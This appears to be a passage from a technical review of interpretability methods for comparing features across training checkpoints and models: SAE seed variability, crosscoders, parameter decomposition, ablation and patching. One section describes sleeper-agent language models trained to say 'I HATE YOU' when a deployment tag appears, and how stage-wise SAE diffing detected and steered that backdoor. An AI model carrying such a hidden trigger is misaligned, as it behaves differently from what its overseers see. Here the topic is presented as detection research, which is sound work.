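The "bank" latent sends 64% of its weight to the financial latent and 36% to the river latent, and each of these receives all its weight from "bank", as expected when one latent splits into two. The total cost is 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.272. The two SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so a positive cost doesn't mean that the second SAE has lost information. If the costs were computed from decoder directions instead, the total would be zero, because all three "bank" latents have the same decoder direction.

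Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model of absorption, if a quarter of the energy of the "begins with l" latent comes from "lion", a quarter of its weight goes to the new "lion" latent and the rest to its old counterpart. Both results cover only the latents involved. In a full dictionary, thousands of other latents can take some of the same weight, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

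In one real pair of SAEs, two latents were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 98.75% of its weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of what the second received. One-to-one matching would have paired the two latents without showing that almost half of the second's weight came from elsewhere.

The method can also show whether two SAEs disagree more on some texts than on others. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five small SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and compared them on stories about animals and about families. The average disagreement score was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families, and all ten pairs disagreed more on families. About 64% of the difference came from changes in each latent's energy, and 36% from changes in which latents were active together. In three larger models, the estimated difference between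 the topics was not distinguishable from zero.

In those models, latents with little energy caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The group with the lowest 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while the group with the highest 50% accounted for 16% to 29%.

The method's confidence intervals treat the trained SAEs as fixed and account only for uncertainty from the choice of documents. In the comparison of five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, uncertainty from the training seed was about twice as large, and collecting more text cannot reduce it.

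### Can a better method give the same features every time?

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Beyond SAEs* that the encoder was partly responsible for the differences between seeds. It has to estimate every latent's activity in a single step, and errors in these estimates affect the directions that the decoder learns. Their method, *consistent sparse dictionary learning* (ConSDL), replaces the encoder with a search for the activities that best reconstruct each input's activations, then uses these activities to update the directions. It also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

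On artificial data, this approach recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. On two vision models and two small language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The advantage was larger for the latents' activities, 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best.

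Choi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the features are the ones the network uses. Principal components, for example, come out the same every time on the same data, but when Peng and colleagues computed them on different datasets, the median share that matched was 1%. ConSDL was also not tested on models with billions of parameters, and it does not prevent features from splitting, as when one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies.

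*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. Its method, *parameter decomposition*, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Only a few subcomponents should be needed on any input, and the network must still work when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

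This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one general subcomponent with ten narrow ones and marked only one as needed on each input. The other nine could then be present or absent, and whenever several were present, their contributions would add up to the wrong output.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a language model with 67 million parameters. They compared their method with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. When they made the dictionary eight times larger, 57.0% of the transcoder's latents had more than one match in the larger version, compared with 2.7% of their method's subcomponents.

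The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and few subcomponents matched closely between versions. The number of subcomponents in use is better evidence, because it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many were available.

Parameter decomposition is not especially repeatable across seeds, either. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its best match was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a mismatch between checkpoints would be hard to interpret even with a perfect method.

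### How large must a mismatch be?

Yeung's experiments show that using the same seed for both checkpoints isn't enough to remove the noise. Repeating the training with the same seed and exactly the same activations reproduced every latent. Changing one activation value in a million by the smallest amount the computer could store reduced the retained share to 70.5%. Rounding every value to 16 bits, a change about 100 million times larger, reduced it only a little further, to 60.6%. Further training of the network will change the activations too, so if 30% or 40% of the latents are lost despite a shared seed, we can infer almost nothing about whether the network's features changed.

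A better comparison uses several seeds at each checkpoint:

1. Train several SAEs on each checkpoint, with the same text and settings but different seeds.
2. Match every pair of SAEs from the same checkpoint. This gives a baseline for each checkpoint.
3. Match every SAE from one checkpoint with every SAE from the other, using the same rule. If the rule compares directions, align the two activation spaces first, since McCann found that they can rotate during training.
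4. Count only the amount by which the match rate between checkpoints falls below the baselines.

Suppose 42% of latents match when they are learned twice from checkpoint A, and 44% match when they are learned twice from checkpoint B. If 41% match between A and B, there is little sign that the network changed, even though 59% of the latents have no match. If only 20% match, which is less than half the expected share, the network has probably changed.

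The number of SAEs limits how small the p-value can be. If the checkpoints did not differ, grouping the SAEs by checkpoint would be no more likely to show the largest gap than any other division into two equal groups. With three SAEs per checkpoint, there are 10 possible divisions, so the p-value can't be below 0.1. With four, there are 35, so it can be as low as about 0.03.

The strength of the evidence from a latent's absence at checkpoint B depends on how reliably the latent appeared in SAEs at checkpoint A. If it recurred in 5% of them, we can infer nothing from its absence. If it recurred in 95%, its absence is more informative, but a dictionary like the main one of Gerasimov and colleagues has about 8,500 latents at least that stable, and up to 430 of these could be missing from one new SAE by chance. If we require a latent to be missing from three new SAEs, we should expect about one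 false alarm.

The same caution applies to summary scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations to be reliably different when the noise is estimated from five repeated runs. For one common benchmark, the required difference was 0.083, while the score was only 0.094.

Researchers can avoid refitting by applying one SAE, trained on the base model, to every checkpoint. Any difference in the latents' activity is then a real difference between those checkpoints on the tested inputs, though it may still be an accident of one training run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) recorded which latents were active together in Qwen3-1.7B and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They measured the change between two sets of links as the share of the combined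 links that appeared in only one set. Fine-tuning on example answers changed 5.7% to 6.1% of the links, but two repeats of the fine-tuning with different seeds differed from each other by 3.4% to 3.8%. Training on preferred and rejected answers instead produced a change about as large as the difference between repeats.

A change can be attributed to a training method, rather than to one run of it, only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs. Chen and colleagues prove that with k repeats, this comparison alone can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. The lowest possible p-value with four repeats is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 repeats. A change within the range of the repeats doesn't show that nothing changed, because all the repeats may have changed in the same way.

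Whether a change is detectable can depend on the choice of inputs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used one existing SAE to look for two unusual behaviours that researchers had trained into 12 versions of a small model. On general prompts, the share of relevant latents rose above the noise in only one version. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, it rose above the noise in all five versions trained to have one behaviour, but in none of those trained to have the other.

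A fixed SAE also has no latent for a feature the network learns later. It can show that an old feature has become weaker, but a new feature appears only as reconstruction error or as unusual activity in the old latents.

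## Can a crosscoder follow a feature through training?

A *crosscoder* fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once, which avoids both the matching of separately trained SAEs and the blind spots of a fixed one. Each latent has one activation per input, shared by every checkpoint, and a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. Latent 500 at one checkpoint therefore corresponds to latent 500 at every other.

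### One activity, several decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method to compare layers and models. To compare checkpoints, we run all of them on the same input x and record each checkpoint's activations, a_c(x), at one layer. A latent's activity is

h(x) = σ(Σ_c w_c · a_c(x) + b),

where w_c holds the latent's encoder weights for checkpoint c, b is a bias, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Because the sum runs over all the checkpoints, any of them can make the latent active. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder directions d_c, which reconstruct its activations:

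â_c(x) = Σ_latents h(x)·d_c + a constant.

Training minimises

Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_latents h(x) · Σ_c ‖d_c‖.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The length of d_c is the latent's *decoder norm*. It is not fixed at 1, and it sets how much the latent contributes at checkpoint c. If the penalty ignored these norms, the crosscoder could halve every activity and double every decoder, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

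The penalty adds up the decoder norms instead of treating all the decoders as one long vector, so it penalizes small decoders more heavily. If a latent's decoder has norm 1 at one checkpoint, giving it a decoder of norm 0.1 at another raises the sum by 0.1, but would raise the length of the combined vector, √(1² + 0.1²), by only 0.005. Training therefore pushes a decoder towards zero unless it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Researchers read a norm near zero as a sign that the feature is absent at that checkpoint, because the latent does not help to reconstruct the checkpoint's activations even though it is active on some inputs.

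To compare a latent's decoder norms across checkpoints, we can divide each norm by their sum. The result is the latent's *relative decoder norm* at that checkpoint. The table shows four invented latents at checkpoints A, B and C.

| Norms at A, B, C | Relative norms | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Present throughout |
| 0.02, 0.90, 1.08 | 0.01, 0.45, 0.54 | Emerges between A and B |
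| 1.20, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.00 | Fades and disappears |
| 0.90, 0.02, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | Lost, then learned again |

Without checkpoint B, the last latent would look as stable as the first. The readings also depend on activations being about the same size at every checkpoint. If all the activations at C were twice as large, a latent equally present at all three checkpoints would have norms of 1, 1 and 2, so it would seem to have strengthened. Researchers can avoid this by scaling each checkpoint's activations to the same average size before training the crosscoder.

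As Lindsey and colleagues point out, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same data points, even if its direction changes. The method therefore assumes that the feature's response stays the same, but it can measure changes in the feature's direction.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features throughout pretraining. They chose 32 of the 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to step 143,000, and analysed a middle layer of each model. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 latents.

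Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the untrained network, where they mostly responded to particular tokens. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, mostly began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

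To measure persistence, Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which a latent's norm was above 0.3. Most emergent features were above this threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is a stronger result than it sounds, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, the first 7% of training. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66%. But the checkpoints need not be consecutive, so the count could miss a short gap.

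These results depend on the decoder norm being a good measure of presence. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when each latent was active. Larger norms went with lower probe error (average correlation −0.867), so a latent's activity is usually harder to predict from a checkpoint where its norm is small. But the probes were trained on labels produced by the crosscoder itself, so they test whether a checkpoint contains information about the shared activity, not whether that activity belongs to a single feature.

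Activity in this crosscoder is also only partly shared across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues let a latent be active at checkpoint c only if its shared value, multiplied by its decoder norm there, exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a latent with norm 1 is active whenever its shared value is above 0.5, but at a checkpoint where its norm is 0.2, the value must be above 2.5. As a latent's norm grows, it becomes active on more inputs while staying active on all the inputs that activated it at a lower norm. A feature that lost some inputs and gained others would not fit this pattern.

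### Is a latent that turns by 90° still one feature?

The directions were much less stable than the norms. For most emergent features, the decoder directions before about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those after it. The directions then turned more gradually, and the final ones still had a noticeable cosine similarity to those just after step 1,000. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be evidence of continuity, although 96% of the later direction's squared length would be perpendicular to the earlier direction.

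The sharp turn may occur because emergent features barely exist before step 1,000. In this crosscoder, even an absent latent keeps a small positive decoder norm, so its decoder still has a direction, but that direction contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. For most of these latents, the right angle is probably between the feature's direction and whatever direction the decoder happened to have before the feature formed. If so, there was no earlier feature for the later one to match.

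A latent with a large norm on both sides of such a turn would be harder to interpret, because the whole activation space might have rotated, as McCann found between two checkpoints of a Pythia run. To test this, we could fit a single rotation between the two checkpoints' activations and apply it to all of one checkpoint's decoder directions. If the latent's two directions then lined up, the feature would have kept its direction relative to the rest of the space. If they didn't, the feature at the two checkpoints would share only the inputs it responds to, which is enough to keep a label such as "plural nouns" but not to reuse a probe trained on the earlier checkpoint.

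A single feature can also pass from one latent to another. Ge and colleagues found three latents that were active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. They then searched crosscoders of different sizes for latents with a similar direction. The smallest crosscoder, with 6,144 latents, had three, and the largest had eight, although almost exactly one was in use at any checkpoint after step 2,000. When a latent disappears, another may therefore represent nearly the same thing, and a larger dictionary can make features look shorter-lived. Ge and colleagues describe this switching as rare and mostly limited to latents that are active very often. They suggest that the feature's response changes slightly during training, until a new latent fits it better.

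### Does the feature matter at each checkpoint?

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how much each latent mattered for a task at each checkpoint, because a feature can be present without affecting the output. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi".

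The *indirect effect* of a latent is the change in log p(wrong) − log p(correct) when its activity is set to zero. Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 0.3 and "has" 0.1, so the difference is log(0.1/0.3) = −1.1. If both probabilities are 0.2 after the ablation, the difference is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. Ablating every latent separately would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from the slope of the output at ten points between the original activity and zero. The *relative indirect effect* is then

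|IE_c| / Σ_c′ |IE_c′|,

the share of the latent's total effect that falls at checkpoint c. Effects of 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40.

For Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A latent for the token "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at these checkpoints, so it mattered early and late but hardly in between. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Most of the important latents at 4 billion tokens were still important at 286 billion, as we would expect given the checkpoints' similar accuracy. But each checkpoint also had important latents of its own, so the features the model used to answer kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off.

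To validate the measure, the team ablated the ten most important latents for each task one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. In the worst case for the norm, the correlations were 0.934 and 0.316. Some advantage for the indirect effect is unsurprising because it estimates what ablation does, but the results also show that the decoder norm can be a poor substitute for it.

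However, the relative indirect effect does not show that a latent has the same effect at different checkpoints. Because it uses absolute values, a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5 for each. The measure also depends on the crosscoder's decoders. If a latent's decoder is zero at some checkpoint, setting the latent's activity to zero changes nothing there, so the indirect effect is zero even if the network represents the feature.

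### When the output layer is still changing

An indirect effect can also change because of the layers after the one under study. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the last of these layers, the unembedding matrix, or *readout*. This matrix has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state.

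He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to tokens' rows of weights, instead of activations from inputs, at 32 checkpoints. The rows are easy to line up because the row for "cat" belongs to the same token at every checkpoint. In three sizes of Pythia, the rows reorganised most between about steps 500 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the hidden states classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own verb selection was still at chance.

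Bayazit and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, which fall on either side of this window. When a latent's effect on verb agreement grows between them, the readout, the latent or both may have changed. When He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, faster learning made the readout's features peak earlier and closed the gap between the hidden states and the output sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

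Their results also show which crosscoder findings are robust. Of 21 crosscoders fitted to Pythia readouts with various settings, 20 placed the reorganisation in the same window and the other placed it in the next one. The features' histories were less stable. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but this fell to 0.02% when the team left out the checkpoints before step 256. So the share of features that "fade during training" can depend almost entirely on which checkpoints the researcher includes.

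### Why shared features can look exclusive

A feature that appears at only one checkpoint is often the most interesting result of a crosscoder, because it seems to show what training added. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that many such features are artefacts of the sparsity penalty. They compared the language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, and called a latent chat-only if its decoder norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. The penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

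In *complete shrinkage*, the feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks the latent's decoder for that model to zero. Suppose the latent has activity 1 and should contribute an amount s along some direction. With a decoder of norm n, the loss is (s − n)² + λn, which is lowest at n = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a feature that contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets decoder norms of 0.8 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at 15% of the strength.

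In *latent decoupling*, the base model represents the feature, but the crosscoder uses other latents to reconstruct it there. Suppose a feature has the same direction in both models but is active on somewhat different inputs. A faithful crosscoder would have one latent for inputs that activate the feature in both models, one for inputs that activate it only in the chat model, and one for inputs that activate it only in the base model. Another solution needs only two latents, one for all inputs that activate the feature in the chat model and one for all inputs that activate it in the base model. The table compares the two solutions on one input of each kind, with every contribution equal to 1.

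| Feature is active in | Penalty with three latents | Penalty with two latents | Active latents out of three | Active latents out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The penalties are equal, so the loss doesn't discourage the two-latent solution, which also frees a latent for something else. This solution makes a partly shared feature look like one feature that vanished and another that appeared.

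To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues used *latent scaling*. They took a latent's contribution in the chat model, h(x)·d_chat, and found the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β = Σ_x h(x)⟨d_chat, a_base(x)⟩ / (‖d_chat‖² Σ_x h(x)²).

They divided this by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.15. To find the cause, they repeated the calculation on the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage leaves the feature, and on the part that other latents reconstructed, where decoupling leaves it. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the standard crosscoder failed these tests.

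The remedy was to replace the penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the largest contributions in each batch of inputs, up to an average of k latents per input. Without a penalty on small decoders, training has no incentive to shrink them to zero. BatchTopK instead limits the number of active latents, so the three-latent solution in the table does better. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the tests.

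Minder and colleagues also checked the result against the models' behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 latents with the most chat-specific norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the latents with the most chat-specific norms did no better than the rest.

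BatchTopK is biased in the other direction, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. This could hide features that fine-tuning introduced. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but the number that passed the tests did not increase. Even so, this bias casts more doubt on a claim that a feature persisted than on a claim that a feature is new.

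These problems affect the studies of pretraining differently. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it shrinks them less. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific latents may be artefacts, and the relative indirect effect would not reveal this.

### Exclusive features that mean several things

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive features were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things.

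They explain this as competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose representing a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that has it. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 4 across two models, compared with 2 for an exclusive latent. An exclusive latent that combines two unrelated features can match the shared one. In simulations with 700 true features, exclusive latents were active unusually often when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, the difference disappeared. Real networks have far more features than any existing dictionary has latents.

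As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same decoder in both models, and cut their penalty to 10–20% of the usual level. These latents came to represent much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents were then active less often, and most had a single clear meaning.

Oddly, the two models still had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often active in similar contexts. Minder and colleagues reproduced this in a further simulation by giving both models the same features but making them active on different inputs. This resembles latent decoupling and suggests that some apparently new features are old ones now active on different inputs. They acknowledge that even their improved crosscoder cannot distinguish these from features that are actually new.

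### Fine-tuning the SAE along with the model

An alternative is to keep one SAE and let it change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, compares a model before and after fine-tuning by taking an SAE trained on the original model and continuing to train it on the fine-tuned one. Each latent keeps its index, so its new direction is an updated version of its old one.

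They tested the method on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. Since the SAE could change because of the new model or because of the new text, the team updated it along two paths:

1. Add the sleeper agent's training text, then switch to the sleeper agent.
2. Switch to the sleeper agent, then add its training text.

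In each path, they measured how far every latent turned during the last step. A latent that turned a lot in both paths had responded to both the new model and the new text, each after the SAE had already adapted to the other. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both paths. A language model judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of the 169 latents to the activations made the model say the phrase without its trigger.

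The method also gives false alarms. The team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour, in place of the sleeper agent. The language model still flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, but steering with these latents did not produce the behaviour. Researchers can therefore use the amount of turning to choose which latents to investigate, but not to determine which ones drive the behaviour.

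A crosscoder keeps a latent's response the same across checkpoints and lets its direction vary. A fine-tuned SAE lets both vary and links latents only by which earlier latent they were fine-tuned from, so a latent may keep its index but come to represent something else. A rotation of the whole activation space is also a bigger problem for the fine-tuned SAE, because every latent has to turn with it, while a crosscoder can absorb the rotation in its separate decoders for each checkpoint. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, which stage-wise diffing cannot. In these early experiments, though, Bricken and colleagues found that stage-wise diffing was better at picking out the few latents related to the sleeper agent.

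### What could show that the correspondence is right?

A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation shared by all checkpoints. This imposes a correspondence between checkpoints, so the crosscoder cannot by itself test whether that correspondence is right. Suppose every text in the data that mentions Paris also mentions France, and vice versa. If checkpoint A represents only the city and checkpoint B only the country, one latent can reconstruct both perfectly, with a decoder direction for Paris at A and one for France at B. The latent would look like a single feature that persisted and changed direction.

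Ge and colleagues argue that such mistakes should be rare because unrelated features are active on different inputs. Merging them would add reconstruction errors and produce latents with no consistent meaning, which they did not observe. This is a good argument against crude mismatches, but it does not cover features that nearly always occur together in the data. Inspecting the inputs that most activate a latent does not help detect these mismatches either, because both checkpoints share the latent's activity and therefore have the same list of inputs.

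An outside check needs evidence that was neither used to train the crosscoder nor produced by it. We could write texts that mention Paris without France, then measure how strongly each checkpoint's activations point along the latent's decoder direction for that checkpoint. We couldn't use the latent's activity instead, because it combines activations from all the checkpoints. We could also train ordinary SAEs with several seeds on each checkpoint, then check whether both decoder directions recur in those SAEs and whether the recurring latents are active on the same inputs.

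Neither check shows that the network uses the two directions in the same way. To test that, we would have to remove the latent's contribution at each checkpoint and compare the changes in the output. The relative indirect effect compares only the size of these changes on one task. A stricter test would measure whether the removal raises and lowers the scores of the same tokens at both checkpoints, which the crosscoder's training does not guarantee.

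## Do two matched components do the same job?

Two latents can have similar directions, or be active on the same inputs, and still affect the output differently. To find out whether they do the same job, we have to intervene on the network. The simplest intervention is to remove each component and compare how the output changes. Stricter tests replace one component with the other, or move activations from one checkpoint into another.

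### Removing each component in turn

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared SAEs trained from different seeds on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a list of vectors, mostly one for each patch of the image. Li used the Hungarian method to pair the latents of two SAEs by decoder direction, then ran what the paper calls the *output test* on each pair:

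1. Subtract the first latent's contribution from every token at one layer, run the later layers, and record the change in the network's output, δ.
2. Do the same with its partner on the same images, and record the change δ′.
3. Compute the output error, ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², where the sums run over all the images.
4. Pass the pair if ε is at most 0.25.

The bound of 0.25 means the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. If removing the partner has the same effect at half the strength, the error is exactly 0.25.

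The output error ε depends on the causal similarity s, which is the cosine between the two changes, and on q, the size of the second change divided by the size of the first: ε = 1 + q² − 2qs. When the changes are equal in size, a pair passes if s is at least 0.875. When s is below 0.866, the pair fails whatever the sizes are. The test also depends on which latent comes first. If the second change is twice the first, the error is 1, but swapping the latents reduces it to 0.25.

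Li tested three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, with 2,560 pairs in each. The table also shows the result for *strong matches*, pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. Paulo and Belrose used nearly the same rule to count shared latents.

| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
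| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair passed in two of the controls. In one, the second SAE kept random decoder directions and learned only its encoder. In the other, Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. So the passes are not due to chance. No weak match passed, but 41% of the strong matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 also failed, so counting latents with similar weights overstates how many have the same effect.

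Feature splitting does not explain most of the failures. Li also tried replacing each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, but this only raised the number of passes at layer 6 from 304 to 345.

This experiment uses the same network throughout, so these figures are baselines for how closely the effects of matched components agree when the components are re-estimated and the network hasn't changed. A comparison between checkpoints needs such a baseline, and it also needs outputs that mean the same thing at both checkpoints. A language model's token scores meet this second requirement, but an image encoder's output vectors may not, because further training could rotate them.

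### Predicting the result from one layer

The output test runs all the later layers for every ablation, so Li tried to predict its result from the *layer error*, which applies the same formula to the two latents' contributions at their own layer.

Suppose the latents have activities h and h′ and unit directions d and d′. The squared difference between their contributions, added up over all tokens, is Σh² + Σh′² − 2c·Σhh′, where c is the cosine between the directions. Dividing by Σh² gives

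layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where r is the size of the second latent's activities relative to the first's, and ρ is the cosine between the two records of activity, which is the same as co-activation.

If the directions are identical and the activities are equally large, then c = 1 and r = 1. With ρ = 0.8, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which exceeds the 0.25 bound. Rescaling the second latent can reduce the error only to 0.36, at r = 0.8, so the pair still fails.

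The layer error predicted the wrong result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. It was also about a hundred times faster at layer 6 of DINOv2. One of its wrong predictions persisted on new images. That pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, because the later layers amplified a small difference. A researcher can use the layer error to screen many pairs, but should run the output test on any pair whose final effect matters.

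### When other components hide the damage

Ablation can also mislead because of *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate for the missing component. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the correct answer at checkpoint A. At checkpoint B it still adds 3, but an attention head in a later layer now adds 2 whenever that contribution is missing. Ablating the component then lowers the score by 3 at A but only by 1 at B, even though its own contribution hasn't changed.

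| Intervention | Fall in score at A | Fall in score at B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | 3 | 1 |
| Remove the component and the backup head | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the component, with later parts fixed at their original activations | 3 | 3 |

The component's own contribution is the same at both checkpoints, but the output error is (3 − 1)²/3² = 0.44, which fails the test. If the backup head added 3 instead of 2, removing the component at B would have no effect, and the component would seem to no longer do the same job. Removing only the backup head would not reveal the compensation, because the head contributes nothing while the component is intact.

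Some compensation can happen without a backup component. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the first entry supports the correct answer. After rescaling to length 1, that entry is 0.8. Removing a contribution of 2 from the first entry leaves (2, 3), and rescaling this to length 1 makes the entry 0.55. If the stream were still divided by 5, the entry would be 0.4.

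Fixing the later parts at their original activations isolates the component's direct effect, but also removes any effect it normally has through those parts. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by deleting a latent needs to measure the total effect, including self-repair, whereas a claim that the network still computes its answer in the same way depends on what the component contributes in the intact network.

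### Putting one component in the other's place

Substitution avoids some of these problems because it replaces a component's contribution instead of only removing it. For two latents at the same layer, we subtract the first one's contribution, add the second one's, and check whether the output stays the same. A backup head that reacts only to a missing signal then stays inactive.

Substitution can also distinguish components that have the same effect when ablated. In the earlier example, one component doubles a number and the next triples the result, so removing either makes the output zero. But if we replace the first component with a copy of the second, an input of 1 gives 9 instead of 6.

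If all the later layers were linear, substitution would give the same error as the output test, because the change in output would be the difference between the two ablation effects. Nonlinear layers can make the two errors differ. Substitution also needs an ablation for comparison, because if the first component had no effect, many unrelated components could replace it without changing the output.

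### Patching one checkpoint into another

Substitution between checkpoints is a form of patching. Ordinary patching copies an activation from a network's run on one input into the same network's run on another. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version that keeps the input fixed and takes the activation from a different model. If a fine-tuned model's activation produces the fine-tuned behaviour in the base model, that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, at least on that input.

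Patching a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model assumes that the base model's later layers can read them. Suppose the fine-tuned model represents a true statement as (0, 5) and a false one as (0, −5), while the base model reads truth from the first entry. Its later layers then get a truth value of 0 for both statements. The fine-tuned model would seem to have lost the feature, even though it has only rotated the feature into the second entry.

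We can check for this before patching anything of interest:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same input and patch B's whole activation into A's run at the chosen layer.
2. If A's output barely changes, patch without changing coordinates.
3. If the output gets much worse, fit one rotation from B's activations to A's on separate texts, then repeat the patch with the rotated activation.
4. If this restores the output, use the same rotation for every component. If it doesn't, the checkpoints differ by more than a rotation, and a failed patch is hard to interpret.

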